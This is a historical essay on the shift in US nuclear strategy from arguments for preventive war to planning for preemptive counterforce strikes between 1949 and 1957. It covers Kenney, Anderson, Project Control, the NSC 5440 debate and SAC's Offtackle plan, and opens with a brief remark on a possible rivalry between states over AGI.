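# From preventive war to preemptive attack in US nuclear strategy, 1949 to 1957, and the question of an AI rivalry

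## Preventive war, preemptive attack and the balance of atomic forces

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Around 1950, some American officers and officials argued for preventive war, which means starting a war now because a rival will probably be stronger later, even though the rival is not about to attack. The idea lost support, and by the mid-1950s planners at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which held the US Air Force's long-range atomic bombers, were increasingly preparing for preemptive attack. This means striking first because the enemy seems about to strike. The shift was gradual and perhaps never complete.

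Either motive could in principle reappear if states compete over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people on most intellectual tasks. For example, a state might believe that a rival would soon be too far ahead to catch.

### Two reasons to strike first

Preventive war and preemptive attack both open with a first strike, and people often confuse them. *Striking First* (2006), a study RAND prepared for the US Air Force, distinguishes them by motive. A state that preempts wants to strike first rather than second, while a state that starts a preventive war wants to fight sooner rather than later, usually because the military balance is moving in the enemy's favour.

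The same raid can be preventive or preemptive, depending on why the attacker launches it. In an invented example, sixty bombers attack a rival's ten bomber bases at dawn. Suppose first that the rival has twenty atomic bombs and will have several hundred in four years. Its crews are on leave and its bombs are in storage. The attacker strikes now because a raid will be much harder later, so the raid begins a preventive war. Now suppose that agents have reported the rival recalling its crews, moving aircraft to forward bases and loading bombs, and that the attacker expects the aircraft to take off that night. The raid is then preemptive, although the attacking aircraft, the targets and the deaths are the same.

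Preventive war and preemption differ in what would happen if the sixty bombers stayed at home. If the rival's crews were on leave, there would be no war that week, and there might never be one, since much could change in four years. If the rival's bombs were reported to be on board already and the reports were right, war would come anyway, and the attacker could only choose who bombed first. If the reports were wrong, the attacker would have mistakenly started the war it feared. The case for preemption therefore depends on correctly reading evidence about hours or days, rather than on a forecast about years, as the case for preventive war does.

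According to RAND, the decision in both cases depends on two factors, how certain the enemy's attack is and how much better off a state would be if it struck first. A distant threat weakens the case for preemption, even when deterrence looks hopeless, because a state that can preempt today can usually still do so later. When the threat is imminent, the state can no longer wait, and its leaders are under severe time pressure.

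Israel provides the standard examples of both preemptive and preventive attack. Its 1967 attack on Egypt, which began the Six-Day War, was preemptive because it aimed to forestall an assault that Israel expected from its neighbours. Its 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility was preventive because the facility posed no immediate danger. RAND regards the 1967 war as arguably the only clearly preemptive war of the preceding century, so there is very little historical evidence of how preemption works in practice. Many real cases fall between the two types, but international law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence and usually rejects a preventive one.

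The US government has used the word "preemption" inconsistently. Its 2002 National Security Strategy applied the word to attacks on threats that were still forming, which is prevention in the older sense. The Defense Department's definition, by contrast, required "incontrovertible evidence" of an imminent attack. RAND rightly considers that too narrow for analysis. Leaders act on what they believe, so an attack launched in the mistaken belief that the enemy is about to attack is still preemptive in motive.

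### Warning, targets and second strikes

A state can preempt only if it has strategic or tactical warning. Strategic warning is intelligence, hours to weeks ahead, that an enemy is preparing to attack. Signs include cancelled leave, aircraft moving to forward bases and unusual radio traffic. Strategic warning comes early enough to act on, but it is ambiguous because an exercise or a defensive precaution can produce similar signs. Tactical warning is the detection of an attack already under way, for example when bombers show up on radar. It is far harder to misread but may come too late for the state to preempt.

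The main Soviet long-range bomber of the early 1950s, the Tu-4, had to cruise at about 175 knots to reach distant targets and could fly at about 350 knots only for short intervals, according to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Attack on the US Through 1957* (1954). If radar detected one 700 nautical miles from an American base (a hypothetical distance), the base would have about four hours' warning at the bomber's cruising speed, and at least two even if it could hold its top speed all the way. The warning would be much shorter if the radar were closer to the base or the bomber slipped past it.

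A counterforce attack targets the enemy's weapons and bases. Early American planning leaned instead toward bombing cities and industry. The archivist William Burr (2020) records in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* that Trojan, the US war plan in effect in early 1949, assigned 133 atomic bombs to 75 Soviet cities. Preemption requires counterforce, because destroying a city does not stop bombers that are about to take off from an airfield elsewhere. SAC called the job of destroying Soviet atomic forces on the ground the blunting task, or Bravo.

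A second strike is retaliation with the forces that survive an enemy's first strike. A force is survivable if enough of it would remain after a first strike to retaliate. A country with a survivable force can ride out an attack, meaning that it can absorb the first strike and then retaliate, so it does not have to launch on warning. When neither side is confident that it could do this, a crisis can become unstable, because each side's fear of being struck first gives both a reason to strike.

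### The presidents, the Joint Chiefs and SAC

Harry Truman, president until January 1953, established the rule that only the president decides on nuclear use. He saw the bomb as different from other weapons. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, his defence officials asked him to give the armed services custody of the bombs, which the civilian Atomic Energy Commission then held. Truman told them that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" and refused, according to the diary of the commission's chairman, which Burr reproduces. He later relaxed his position on custody.

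His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, was more willing to rely on nuclear weapons, partly to save money. Under his "New Look" policy of October 1953, the United States would treat them in a war "as available for use as other munitions". The historian David Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that this meant any major war with the Soviet Union would be a nuclear war.

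The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior officers of the armed services, advised both presidents and approved the war plans. Strategic Air Command (SAC), founded in March 1946, would have carried out most of the atomic bombing. General Curtis LeMay led it from 1948 to 1957. The U.S. Air Force's *The Emergence of the Strategic Air Command* credits him with turning a training organisation into a force ready for combat. The Air Force was praising its own general, but SAC's fleet did grow. On 1 January 1950 the United States had 225 bombers modified to carry atomic weapons, the total of three types listed in *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997). At the end of 1953 SAC had 329 of the new B-47 jet bombers, up from 62 a year earlier, and 185 of the much larger B-36s, with more than 500 tankers to refuel them in the air.

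### The forces on each side, 1949 to 1955

American warhead numbers for these years are official figures from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). The Soviet numbers are later estimates by outsiders and are much less reliable. Even two decades after the Cold War, Russia had released very little about the size of its stockpile (Kristensen and Norris, *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, 2013). The estimates below appear in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table posted by an Indian disarmament coalition.

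Figures for Soviet aircraft are even patchier. The 1950 figure comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber*, and the 1954 figure is the CIA's estimate at the time.

| Year | US warheads (official) | Soviet warheads (later estimate) | Soviet Tu-4 bombers in service (able to reach most US targets one way only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | – |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | more than 270 |
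| 1951 | 438 | 25 | – |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 | – |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 | – |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 | about 1,000 (1 January, US estimate at the time) |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | – |

The CNDP table also gives American figures, which are higher than the official ones, at 235 warheads for 1949 and 3,057 for 1955. They don't contradict the official counts, because each is the midpoint between the official count for that year and the next. The compilers seem to have adjusted mid-year counts to the end of December. If the Soviet estimates are also year-end figures, the comparison above makes the Soviet arsenal look slightly larger relative to the American one than it was. The first Soviet entries are also less certain than they look. Holloway found in Soviet records that by 28 December 1949 there was enough plutonium for a second and a third bomb, after the one used in the August test.

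Between 1949 and 1955 the American lead in atomic bombs grew every year, from 169 to more than 2,200, but the ratio of American to Soviet bombs fell from 170 to 1 to about 12 to 1. An officer who watched the ratio saw an advantage running out. The growing numerical lead was less reassuring than it sounds, because the damage the Soviet Union could do depended on how many of its own bombs got through, and the 200 it had by 1955 were already a great many.

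The Soviet Union had difficulty getting its bombs to the United States. Its Tu-4 bomber, a copy of the American B-29 used against Hiroshima, could fly out about 1,700 nautical miles and return, which was not far enough for a round trip to the United States. On a one-way flight from the Chukotski area, the corner of Siberia nearest Alaska, a standard Tu-4 could reach targets north-west of a curve from San Diego to Lake Superior. A version stripped of most of its guns could reach everything except Florida, though the CIA had no evidence that the Soviet Union had built any. In February 1954 the agency judged that the Soviet Union, at maximum effort, could launch about 300 aircraft in a surprise attack. Some 250 might arrive if nobody shot at them, and some of those would be escorts or jamming aircraft without bombs. The intelligence chiefs of the Army and Navy dissented because they thought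 the evidence too thin for any definite number of arrivals.

American officials were thus working with estimates that later research has lowered. The CIA put the Soviet stockpile at the end of 1953 at about 240 bombs, give or take a third, if all were of a standard 40-kiloton type; the later estimate for that year is 120. The CIA also expected about 500 heavy turboprop bombers by the end of 1957. Norris and Cochran count 30 at that date, plus 23 heavy jet bombers. Their tally of Soviet strategic bombers starts only in 1956, with 40 aircraft, and omits the Tu-4s. Anyone judging the decisions of the early 1950s has to use the inflated numbers, because those were the numbers officials had at the time.

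Bombs were also becoming far more powerful. The hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb uses an atomic explosion to ignite a second fuel, and Holloway traces how quickly both countries mastered it:

- 29 August 1949: first Soviet atomic test, several years before the CIA had thought it probable.
- 1 November 1952: the American "Mike" test, with a yield of 10 megatons (equal to 10 million tons of TNT).
- August 1953: Soviet test of an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb.
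- Spring 1954: a series of American tests, one of them of 15 megatons, more than 1,000 times the Hiroshima bomb.
- November 1955: Soviet test showing that it too could build a full hydrogen bomb.

Between 1953 and 1955, the number of warheads in the American stockpile roughly doubled, while their combined yield rose from 73 megatons to 2,880, according to the Department of Energy.

### Why bombers on the ground were such good targets

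A bomber on the ground is nearly helpless against an atomic attack. Blast that a concrete shelter would withstand can break its thin metal skin and long wings or set its fuel on fire. The aircraft of the early 1950s stood in the open, dozens to a base, so one atomic bomb that landed reasonably close could ruin most of them, along with the runway, the fuel store and the crews' quarters. The attacker therefore needed neither great accuracy nor a large stockpile. At the end of 1953, by the U.S. Air Force's count, SAC's people and aircraft were spread over 29 bases at home and ten overseas. The later estimate of 120 Soviet bombs for that year works out at about three per base. Many would never have arrived, since the CIA expected up to a quarter of the attacking aircraft to fail for reasons unrelated to American defences, but three per base still allowed for considerable losses.

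Quick take-off would have been one answer, but most of the force could not manage it in these years. A bomber that is not standing ready needs its crew found and briefed, its tanks filled, its engines checked and its bomb loaded. The Mark 4 bomb, which entered the stockpile in 1949, weighed 10,800 pounds (nearly five tonnes), which made it hard to load. As long as the Atomic Energy Commission kept custody, the Air Force also had to obtain the bomb first. These preparations took hours. Later in the Cold War, according to Norris and Cochran, SAC kept about 30 percent of its bombers on alert, ready to be airborne in roughly fifteen minutes. That required crews to live beside aircraft that were already fuelled and armed.

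Soviet bombers had the same weakness, and to reach the United States in numbers they would also have had to move to forward bases first. The CIA judged that the Chukotski area had only four airfields fit for even limited bomber staging, supplied mainly by sea in the ice-free months. American intelligence could have noticed bombers gathering there, and SAC would have had only a few airfields to attack.

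## The case for attacking before the Soviet Union caught up, and its rejection

Around 1950, the American officers and officials who favoured attacking the Soviet Union argued roughly that war was likely at some point and that, because the Soviet arsenal was growing, a war fought soon would be less damaging than one fought later. Simple arithmetic helps to show when this argument works, and why the growth of Soviet atomic forces at first made the case for attacking look urgent and then, within about five years, defeated it.

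### Comparing war now with war later

A government that attacks now gets a war for certain. A government that waits may or may not get one. Let N be the cost of war now, L the cost of a later war, and p the probability that the later war happens if the government waits. Waiting then has an expected cost of p × L, and attacking is the cheaper choice when

N < p × L, which is the same as p > N ÷ L.

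The ratio N ÷ L is a threshold. If the government thinks a later war is more likely than that, attacking "pays".

Suppose that war now would kill 10 million people and war later would kill 60 million. (These figures, like all the casualty figures below, are invented.) The threshold is 10 ÷ 60, or one in six. A government that puts the chance of a later war at one in four would expect 15 million deaths from waiting, so it would attack. Now suppose that the rival already has enough bombs to hit back, so war now would kill 40 million. The threshold rises to two in three. The same government still expects 15 million deaths from waiting, which is fewer than from attacking, so it should wait.

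| Situation (invented figures, millions of dead) | War now | War later | Attacking pays if the chance of a later war exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival has no atomic bombs, and nobody expects it to build many | 8 | 10 | 4 in 5 |
| Rival has a few bombs and will soon have many | 10 | 60 | 1 in 6 |
| Rival can deliver a fair number of bombs even after a first strike | 40 | 60 | 2 in 3 |
| Rival can already do as much damage as it ever will | 60 | 60 | never |

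The threshold falls so steeply between the first two rows because a forecast that the rival will get the weapons is enough to raise the damage expected from a later war. The damage expected from an immediate war rises only when the rival has the weapons and can use them after being attacked. In the period between the forecast and the weapons, attacking looks likely to bring little damage in return, and anyone who believes the forecast will feel that this period is running out.

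Once the window for a preventive attack has closed, more bombs do little to reopen it for the attacker. They increase the damage to the rival, but they reduce the attacker's own losses only if they destroy the rival's bombers before take-off.

### What the comparison leaves out

The probability of a later war is the least reliable number in the comparison because it is a guess about years of future politics. An essay published by the Carnegie Council describes preventive war as a gamble on the distant future. With a threshold of one in six, a government should wait if it puts the chance of war at one in ten, but attack if it puts the chance at one in four. Probably no evidence available in 1950 could have shown which of those estimates was right.

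The comparison also assumes that a war now would prevent a later one. If there is a probability q that the rival recovers and fights again, the threshold becomes N ÷ L + q. If a war now would kill 10 million people and a later war 60 million, a one-in-ten chance of a second war raises the threshold from about 17 percent to about 27 percent.

*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes the Harmon Report, a study of atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities that the Joint Chiefs released in 1949. The report concluded that the bombing would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not much weaken the public's will to fight, and might even strengthen it. So when the Soviet Union could barely retaliate against the United States, the United States probably lacked the bombs to finish the war quickly. By the time it had them, the Soviet Union could hit back, so there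 may never have been a year when the United States could have won a preventive war quickly and with little retaliation.

Much depends on whose deaths the government counts. Suppose that 1 million of the 10 million dead in a war now would be American, and 30 million of the 60 million dead in a later one. A government that cared only about its own citizens would then attack if it thought the chance of a later war was greater than one in thirty. A similar imbalance made the argument for attacking tempting in 1950, when few Soviet bombers could have reached the United States. Western Europeans were in a different position because, according to early American studies, the Soviet army would overrun much of the continent.

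The formula also treats p as fixed, although waiting can change it. The rival's government may fall or moderate its aims, and fear of retaliation may make both sides more careful. A government that attacked would probably never learn whether it had guessed right. *Historical Trends on Preemption* includes a warning that heading off a threat may destroy the evidence that the threat existed.

Many Americans would also have rejected the formula at once on moral grounds, because it treats killing 10 million people as no worse than accepting a risk with the same expected number of deaths. Truman opposed preventive war in his memoirs, writing that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." According to Gentile, preventive war never became official policy partly because of a national ideal of not striking first, and partly because nobody could say what would justify an attack. It was unclear,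 for example, whether hostile speeches or possession of the bomb would be enough.

### Kenney, Matthews and Anderson in 1950

Even before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, some officers wanted to revise the rule against striking first. Gentile traces this to the board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. In December 1947 its members urged the country to rethink what counted as aggression and to be ready to take offensive measures before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs forwarded the board's report to the White House with those paragraphs bracketed for Truman's attention, and acknowledged that the decision was political and his to make. Gentile treats the proposal as preventive war, but the board's wording was loose enough to cover preemption too.

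General George Kenney made a much more direct case when he wrote to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, on 29 April 1950, eight months after the first Soviet test. Kenney had led SAC before LeMay, until Vandenberg removed him for running it badly, and now commanded the Air University in Alabama. He was writing after a conference of senior commanders in Puerto Rico. Burr (2007) has published excerpts from the conference proceedings. The commanders heard a very pessimistic intelligence briefing and went through Offtackle, the current war plan, under which bombers flying mainly from Britain would attack 123 Soviet cities over several months. Vandenberg wondered what good it would do to knock out Soviet industry if the Soviet army had meanwhile overrun Europe.

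Kenney (1950) thought that waiting for a Soviet attack would be disastrous. He expected Western Europe to fall, very probably along with Britain, and saw no hope of repeating the Normandy landings. American air defences would still be too weak in mid-1952, and might not intercept a single bomber in the first wave of a surprise attack. If the attacks continued every day for a week, after well-planned sabotage, he doubted that the country could go on fighting. The public might demand that the government ask for terms. He also worried about how long SAC would take to launch its first atomic strike after the order came, and thought this delay would be so hard to shorten that it was another argument for attacking first.

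Kenney used figures from the top of the range. He thought the Soviet Union might have 300 atomic bombs by mid-1952, whereas the later estimate for that year is 50. He conceded that the true figure might be much lower, but he recalled that the United States had underestimated Japan before the Second World War and insisted that planners had to deal in possibilities. That rule is reasonable for deciding how many fighters to buy but dangerous for deciding whether to start a war, because exaggerating a rival's future strength makes a later war look worse and so strengthens the case for attacking now.

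He concluded that the only way to be certain of winning was "to take the offensive as soon as possible". But he wrote that this was "wrongly termed" preventive war, because the United States was already at war. He argued that the Cold War was a state of war by all previous definitions, that the United States was not winning it, and that a country at war need not tell its opponent what it will do next.

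Under the definitions used here, Kenney was proposing a preventive war. He expected the Soviet Union to be far more dangerous in 1952, and he did not claim that it was about to attack. But his choice of words removed the need to defend an estimate of how likely war was, which was the hardest part of the case. If war has already begun, p is 1, and attacking is the better choice whenever war now would be less harmful than war later.

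Kenney knew the decision was not Vandenberg's to make. He suggested that the Air Force might at least educate the public, or keep it from becoming too apathetic. Burr thinks the letter may have had little effect on Vandenberg, though historians disagree about how influential such views were in general.

Francis Matthews, the secretary of the Navy, took a similar idea to the public in August 1950, two months into the Korean War. Speaking at the Boston Navy Yard, he called on Americans to declare themselves willing to pay any price for a peaceful world, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The government disowned the speech. In the passages that Gentile quotes, Matthews did not mention the military balance or a limited time in which to act. He seems to have wanted the United States to be ready to start a war to force the Soviet Union to behave better, which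 is closer to an ultimatum than to Kenney's plan.

Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, part of Kenney's Air University, gave an interview that ended his command. He said that if ordered, he could "break up Russia's five a-bomb nests in a week", and that he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilisation.

Anderson also made a theoretical case for attacking first. He was the main author of a report on the air campaign against Japan for the US Strategic Bombing Survey, the official study of wartime bombing. In it he argued that an enemy commits an overt act of war when it builds a force intended to destroy America eventually, so destroying that force before the enemy can use it is defence, not aggression. At the college, he taught that most attacking bombers would reach their targets, so the offensive was the only real defence.

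Like Kenney, Anderson dated the start of the war to before any shooting. But by his rule the Soviet Union also had grounds to attack, because the United States had 299 atomic warheads in 1950 and a plan to drop many of them on Soviet cities.

His promise to do the job in a week also depended on SAC knowing where to aim. According to Burr, the commanders at the April conference had been especially worried about how little they knew of the locations of key Soviet nuclear sites. The Soviet government would still have had any bombs that the raid missed, and strong reason to use them.

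Vandenberg relieved Anderson of his post. According to Gentile, he did so because Anderson had openly challenged the official policy of containing the Soviet Union rather than rolling it back, and had frightened the American public. But the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote to Anderson shortly afterwards that the affair had put his view before the country more forcefully than would otherwise have been possible.

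### Plans to use the lead while it lasted, 1953 and 1954

The Soviet hydrogen-bomb test of August 1953 shortened the time left before the Soviet Union caught up. In "The Coming National Crisis", a paper written that year, Air Force officers warned that the United States was heading for a military position it could not manage, and would have to decide what to do before reaching it.

Eisenhower himself raised the question in September 1953, in a memorandum to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He worried that if the United States had to stay prepared indefinitely to inflict instant and greater damage on an enemy, the cost might drive it either to war or to some form of dictatorial government. Americans might then have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the most favourable moment. Eisenhower was asking about a future he wanted to avoid,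 and he did not recommend a war. But he had identified another cost that the simple comparison leaves out, the cost of staying armed, which the country bears even if the later war never comes. If W stands for that cost, the comparison favours attacking when N < W + p × L.

Project Control was an attempt to get the benefits of superiority without a full-scale war. Colonel Raymond Sleeper, who led it at the Air War College, had studied how Britain used aircraft to coerce rebellious tribes in the Middle East in the 1920s and 1930s. From August 1953 his team examined whether the Western powers could have restrained Germany and Japan in a similar way before the Second World War, then applied its findings to the Soviet Union. The Air Force gave the study a high priority but very little money, so Sleeper relied heavily on borrowed staff and more than a hundred students working part-time.

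The team's plan for the Soviet Union began with persuasion. The United States would fly patrols close to Soviet territory and reconnaissance missions over it, and would press for the unification of Germany and the end of the iron curtain. If persuasion failed, the United States would apply direct pressure, including an atomic offensive mainly against Soviet military targets, especially long-range aircraft. The last phase covered the administration of the country, and the team looked for groups in Soviet society that might replace the Communist government.

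Project Control depended on American superiority in nuclear weapons and the means of delivering them, which the team assumed would last until at least 1957. Once that superiority ended, coercion would no longer work. The plan therefore had the same deadline as Kenney's proposal. It also carried much of the same danger, because the Soviet Union would give way only if it believed the atomic offensive would follow. If it refused, the United States would have to back down or start the war.

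Sleeper briefed the Air Force's senior commanders in May 1954, and then Defense Secretary Charles Wilson, CIA director Allen Dulles and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Radford was enthusiastic and wanted the plan to go to the White House. He believed the United States had the military power to carry it out, but he was unsure how the allies would receive it and thought controlling the Soviet Union would require their unanimous agreement. Later that year Sleeper returned to a bomber unit, and with nobody to promote them, his proposals soon faded.

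The Joint Chiefs' Advance Study Group made the bluntest proposal in 1954, when it raised the option of deliberately bringing on a war with the Soviet Union before Soviet hydrogen weapons became a real menace. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, objected that this would violate the principles on which the country was founded. His objection would have applied equally in 1950, when the Soviet Union had about five bombs, but by 1954 there was also a strong objection based on self-interest.

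### How Soviet retaliation changed the calculation

American officials' estimates of Soviet nuclear strength rose sharply in June 1954. The figures appear in NSC 5422, a study by the planning board of the National Security Council (1954), where the president discussed foreign and military policy with his senior advisers. A year earlier, American intelligence had put the combined explosive yield of the Soviet stockpile at 6 megatons and expected it to reach 25 megatons in 1957. Now it estimated that the stockpile had already reached 25 megatons.

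The planners expected the Soviet stockpile to have a total yield of 172 megatons in 1959 if the Soviet Union used only designs it had already tested, and between 860 and 4,300 megatons if it mastered more advanced ones. Even the lowest figure was more than twice the yield of the entire American stockpile in 1953. They also expected the yield of the largest Soviet weapon to grow from 1 megaton to 10.

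The planners concluded that a total war fought between 1956 and 1959 would threaten the survival of both Western civilisation and the Soviet regime. For the purposes of the calculation, a war at the end of the decade could hardly be worse, so the damage expected from war now was approaching the damage expected from war later.

The planners also expected a later war to become less likely. Each side would fear retaliation and might see no military advantage in exchanging nuclear attacks. The result could be mutual deterrence, with both sides strongly inhibited from starting a general war. Kenney had assumed that a stronger Soviet Union would be more likely to attack, but the planners thought it might press harder in local conflicts while remaining extremely reluctant to risk nuclear attack on its own territory.

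The planners thought deterrence would weaken if Soviet leaders came to believe that a surprise attack could destroy the American bombers. They therefore wanted the United States to take all practicable measures to protect its ability to retaliate, and described the necessary spending as "a prerequisite to U.S. survival".

Protecting the bombers was an alternative to preventive war. If enough of them could survive an attack, the Soviet Union would have no good reason to launch one, however many bombs it built. Some planners also wanted to explore an agreement to limit armaments, which they thought would be cheaper and more certain than any other remedy in the study. Others doubted that any safe agreement was possible, because nobody could be sure of accounting for the nuclear material the Soviet Union had already produced.

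The planners dated the worst danger to 1956 and after, so an advocate of attack could have accepted every figure in the study and still argued that 1954 was the last good year to attack. But even then the United States was no longer safe from retaliation. By the end of 1954 the same planning board believed that the Soviet Union could already do serious damage to the United States and devastate its main allies.

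Asked about preventive war at a press conference that August, Eisenhower called it an impossibility under modern conditions. If the term meant anything, he said, it meant a quick action that spared the world a far greater disaster later. But a war that left several cities in ruins, with many thousands of people dead and injured, would itself be the disaster. He added that he would not seriously listen to anyone who proposed a preventive war.

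### The debate over NSC 5440

The Joint Chiefs were still uneasy about the shrinking lead. When the National Security Council reviewed national policy on 24 November 1954, Radford said the Chiefs could guarantee success in a limited or full-scale war only if the war came before the Soviet Union achieved "atomic plenty", enough weapons to do crippling damage. After that, the United States could no longer count on Moscow being afraid to start a general war. The Chiefs believed the Soviet Union would eventually force a confrontation, according to the council's minutes (National Security Council, 1954), and Radford expected a showdown by 1959 or 1960 if the United States kept merely reacting to Communist moves.

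This is the reasoning behind preventive war, but Radford did not propose one. He called for "forestalling" Communist action but declined to say how, explaining that the steps would be diplomatic, economic and political as well as military. Robert Cutler, the president's special assistant, suggested that Radford wanted the United States to run greater risks of war without trying to provoke one.

Dulles pressed Radford on what this could achieve. He agreed that America's position was generally deteriorating in one respect, the approaching nuclear balance, but said that nothing the United States did around the edges of the Soviet Union would stop Soviet bomb production. Production could be stopped only "in Russia itself", which meant war. Later in the meeting, Dulles said that the Chiefs had not suggested any way of preventing the nuclear balance. Radford said that he could reply only in a negative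 way, and went on to describe French policy in North Africa.

Eisenhower was impatient with the discussion. He said that if the United States were going to be as weak in 1960 as Radford feared, the Soviet Union could get what it wanted without a war. He insisted that he saw no fundamental disagreement about policy among his advisers.

The Chiefs, though, treated a later war as close to inevitable, while the planning board thought it unlikely. The board set out its view in NSC 5440, a draft of a new basic policy that the National Security Council (1954) received in December. It expected the Soviet Union to be able to strike a crippling blow at the United States within about five years, but judged that this would "almost certainly" not tempt the Soviets to start a general war unless they believed they could first destroy or neutralise American retaliatory power. A war in 1954 might still have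 looked like the lesser evil if the Chiefs were right about the odds, but on the board's estimate it would have meant accepting an enormous loss to avoid an unlikely one.

The planners acknowledged that the United States could not foresee halting the growth of Soviet nuclear forces except through agreement with Moscow or "large-scale military action", and wrote that starting such action for this purpose was unacceptable to both the United States and its major allies. Later in the document, they wrote more generally that America and its partners "must reject the concept of preventive war" and must also do nothing meant to provoke a war.

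A longer explanation followed in brackets, which the board used for wording that its members had not agreed on. According to this explanation, provocative acts might lose the government the public support it would need in a real war. They might also convince Soviet leaders that the United States was bent on aggression and that they "may feel that they have no choice but to initiate war themselves". The original comparison also left out this risk. If the rival learns that a government is considering a preventive attack, the chance of war goes up even if the attack never comes.

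Eisenhower's advisers discussed the draft on 21 December. The Chiefs had objected to many parts of it the evening before, in effect repeating Radford's position. General Nathan Twining, who represented them at the meeting, had nothing to add. Dulles began from the premise that "of course we have ruled out preventive war" and spent his time on the milder alternatives (National Security Council, 1954).

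One option was to use the remaining years of American superiority to break China and Eastern Europe away from Moscow. Dulles expected this to lead to general war. Even if it did not, he said, the Soviet Union would keep its bombs, and the attempt would almost certainly break up the Western alliance. He thought an ultimatum over the next country the Soviet Union tried to take might work, but it would also leave the Soviet nuclear arsenal untouched and be disastrous for allied unity.

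Losing its allies would have hurt the United States militarily as well as diplomatically, because in the early 1950s SAC could not carry out its war plan without British bases. Burr has published the record of a July 1952 meeting at which British officials, worried that Washington might do something rash, argued that nuclear deterrence could keep the Cold War from turning into a real war. Washington would therefore have needed British help to launch an attack that these officials thought unnecessary.

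Dulles also had a more hopeful reason for waiting. He expected the Soviet bloc to loosen over time as nationalism grew in Eastern Europe and China became more independent. If Moscow eventually had to consult its partners before taking sudden action, the threat would be much smaller. He was arguing that war could become less likely with time, a possibility Kenney had left out of his reasoning in 1950.

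George Humphrey, the Treasury secretary, agreed that preventive war was "obviously out", and so was any aggressive attempt to roll back Communism. He thought the United States would have to learn to live, as other nations had for centuries, with a balance of power in which neither side dared to attack. He was willing to abandon places the country did not intend to defend, including Indochina.

Eisenhower objected to this last point. He argued that if the Communists took India, the Middle East would follow, and that Humphrey's approach would lead to a situation "which would necessitate resort to preventive war". He had called such a war impossible four months earlier, but in private he could still raise it as the final result of a series of losses. He meant it as a reason to defend India, and nobody at the meeting took it as a proposal.

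The council adopted the revised policy in January 1955 as NSC 5501, which still rejected preventive war. The draft also committed the United States to keeping its nuclear bombers safe from a Soviet "knockout blow, even by surprise". It ruled out starting a war in response to growing Soviet strength, but left open what SAC should do if Soviet bombers seemed about to take off.

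## Why war plans came to depend on hitting Soviet bombers on the ground

In the spring of 1950, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) could have done very little to stop Soviet bombers that seemed about to take off. Its war plan was aimed at cities, its crews would have needed almost a week to drop the first bombs, and nobody could have told them which airfields to hit. By January 1954 the Joint Chiefs had made destroying the Soviet atomic force SAC's top priority, because the Soviet Union now had enough bombs that any bomber SAC did not destroy might reach an American city the next day.

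### Offtackle and its six-day wait

General John B. Montgomery, SAC's director of operations, explained the Offtackle plan at the Puerto Rico conference on 26 April 1950, just before Kenney's letter. Strategic Air Command (1950) reported there that it had 512 bombers, exactly half of which could carry an atomic bomb. The first squadrons would leave for Britain the day after the plan took effect. They would finish the move on the fifth day, and the first atomic strike would follow on the sixth.

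That strike would use 70 bombs against 32 target areas. A force of 201 medium bombers would fly from Britain and enter Soviet airspace north-east of Leningrad and along the Black Sea, while a few of the larger B-36s flew from North America. Most of the aircraft would carry no atomic bomb. Each one that did would fly with two to four others, to help jam enemy radar and give the defenders more aircraft to chase. The force would finish bombing about four hours after crossing the border.

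Montgomery said that later strikes would bring the total to 123 cities within 30 to 40 days if the British bases stayed usable. The figure was 30 days in the text that Strategic Air Command (1950) prepared for his talk. Both are shorter than the several months in Burr's account of the plan.

SAC could not be sure of its British bases. Its medium bombers could not fly from the United States to most of their targets and back, so the plan put 349 bombers, 48 reconnaissance aircraft and 81 fighters on eight British airfields. Three of these, near Oxford, had runways too short for the B-29. The anti-aircraft defence consisted of a few heavy machine guns, and nobody had settled who would guard the aircraft against saboteurs. LeMay warned the conference that without proper air defence over the forward bases, SAC stood a very good chance of losing its entire striking force. General Ennis Whitehead,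 who was responsible for the air defence of the United States, believed that if even a few atomic bombs hit America, Britain would declare itself neutral the next day.

A delay of six days mattered little to a plan for bombing industry, because targets such as steel mills would not move in that time. SAC lacked usable target material for 63 of the 123 cities, but Montgomery expected crews to manage without it. The bomb destroyed such a wide area that a crew could probably find an unphotographed city on radar and hit enough of it.

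Soviet bombers were a much harder target because they could move. Montgomery said that if SAC waited until war began to send reconnaissance aircraft to find them, the search would cover hundreds of square miles and take too long. Cloud might hide the airfields, and the crews would miss some areas. Soviet commanders would also notice the reconnaissance and would probably move the bombers before SAC could plan a raid. He concluded that SAC had to know where the Soviet atomic forces were before war began, and that this would require agents inside the country as well as aerial photography.

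LeMay then argued that bombing industry was no longer enough. He expected the Soviet Union to be able to deliver at least 45 atomic bombs on the United States by the middle of 1952, and perhaps 90. Destroying Soviet factories would win the war in the long run, but that would be "an empty victory" if the United States had been destroyed in the meantime. He read from a recent study in which the Joint Chiefs concluded that once both countries could devastate each other, the one that struck first and succeeded would gain a tremendous military advantage.

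He asked for current intelligence on where the Soviet atomic force was, reliable information about whether Soviet leaders intended to use it, and a SAC that could destroy it from American bases within hours. He also wanted the government to re-examine policies that implied the country must absorb the first atomic blow. He said SAC could not carry out its mission after an atomic attack on its bases.

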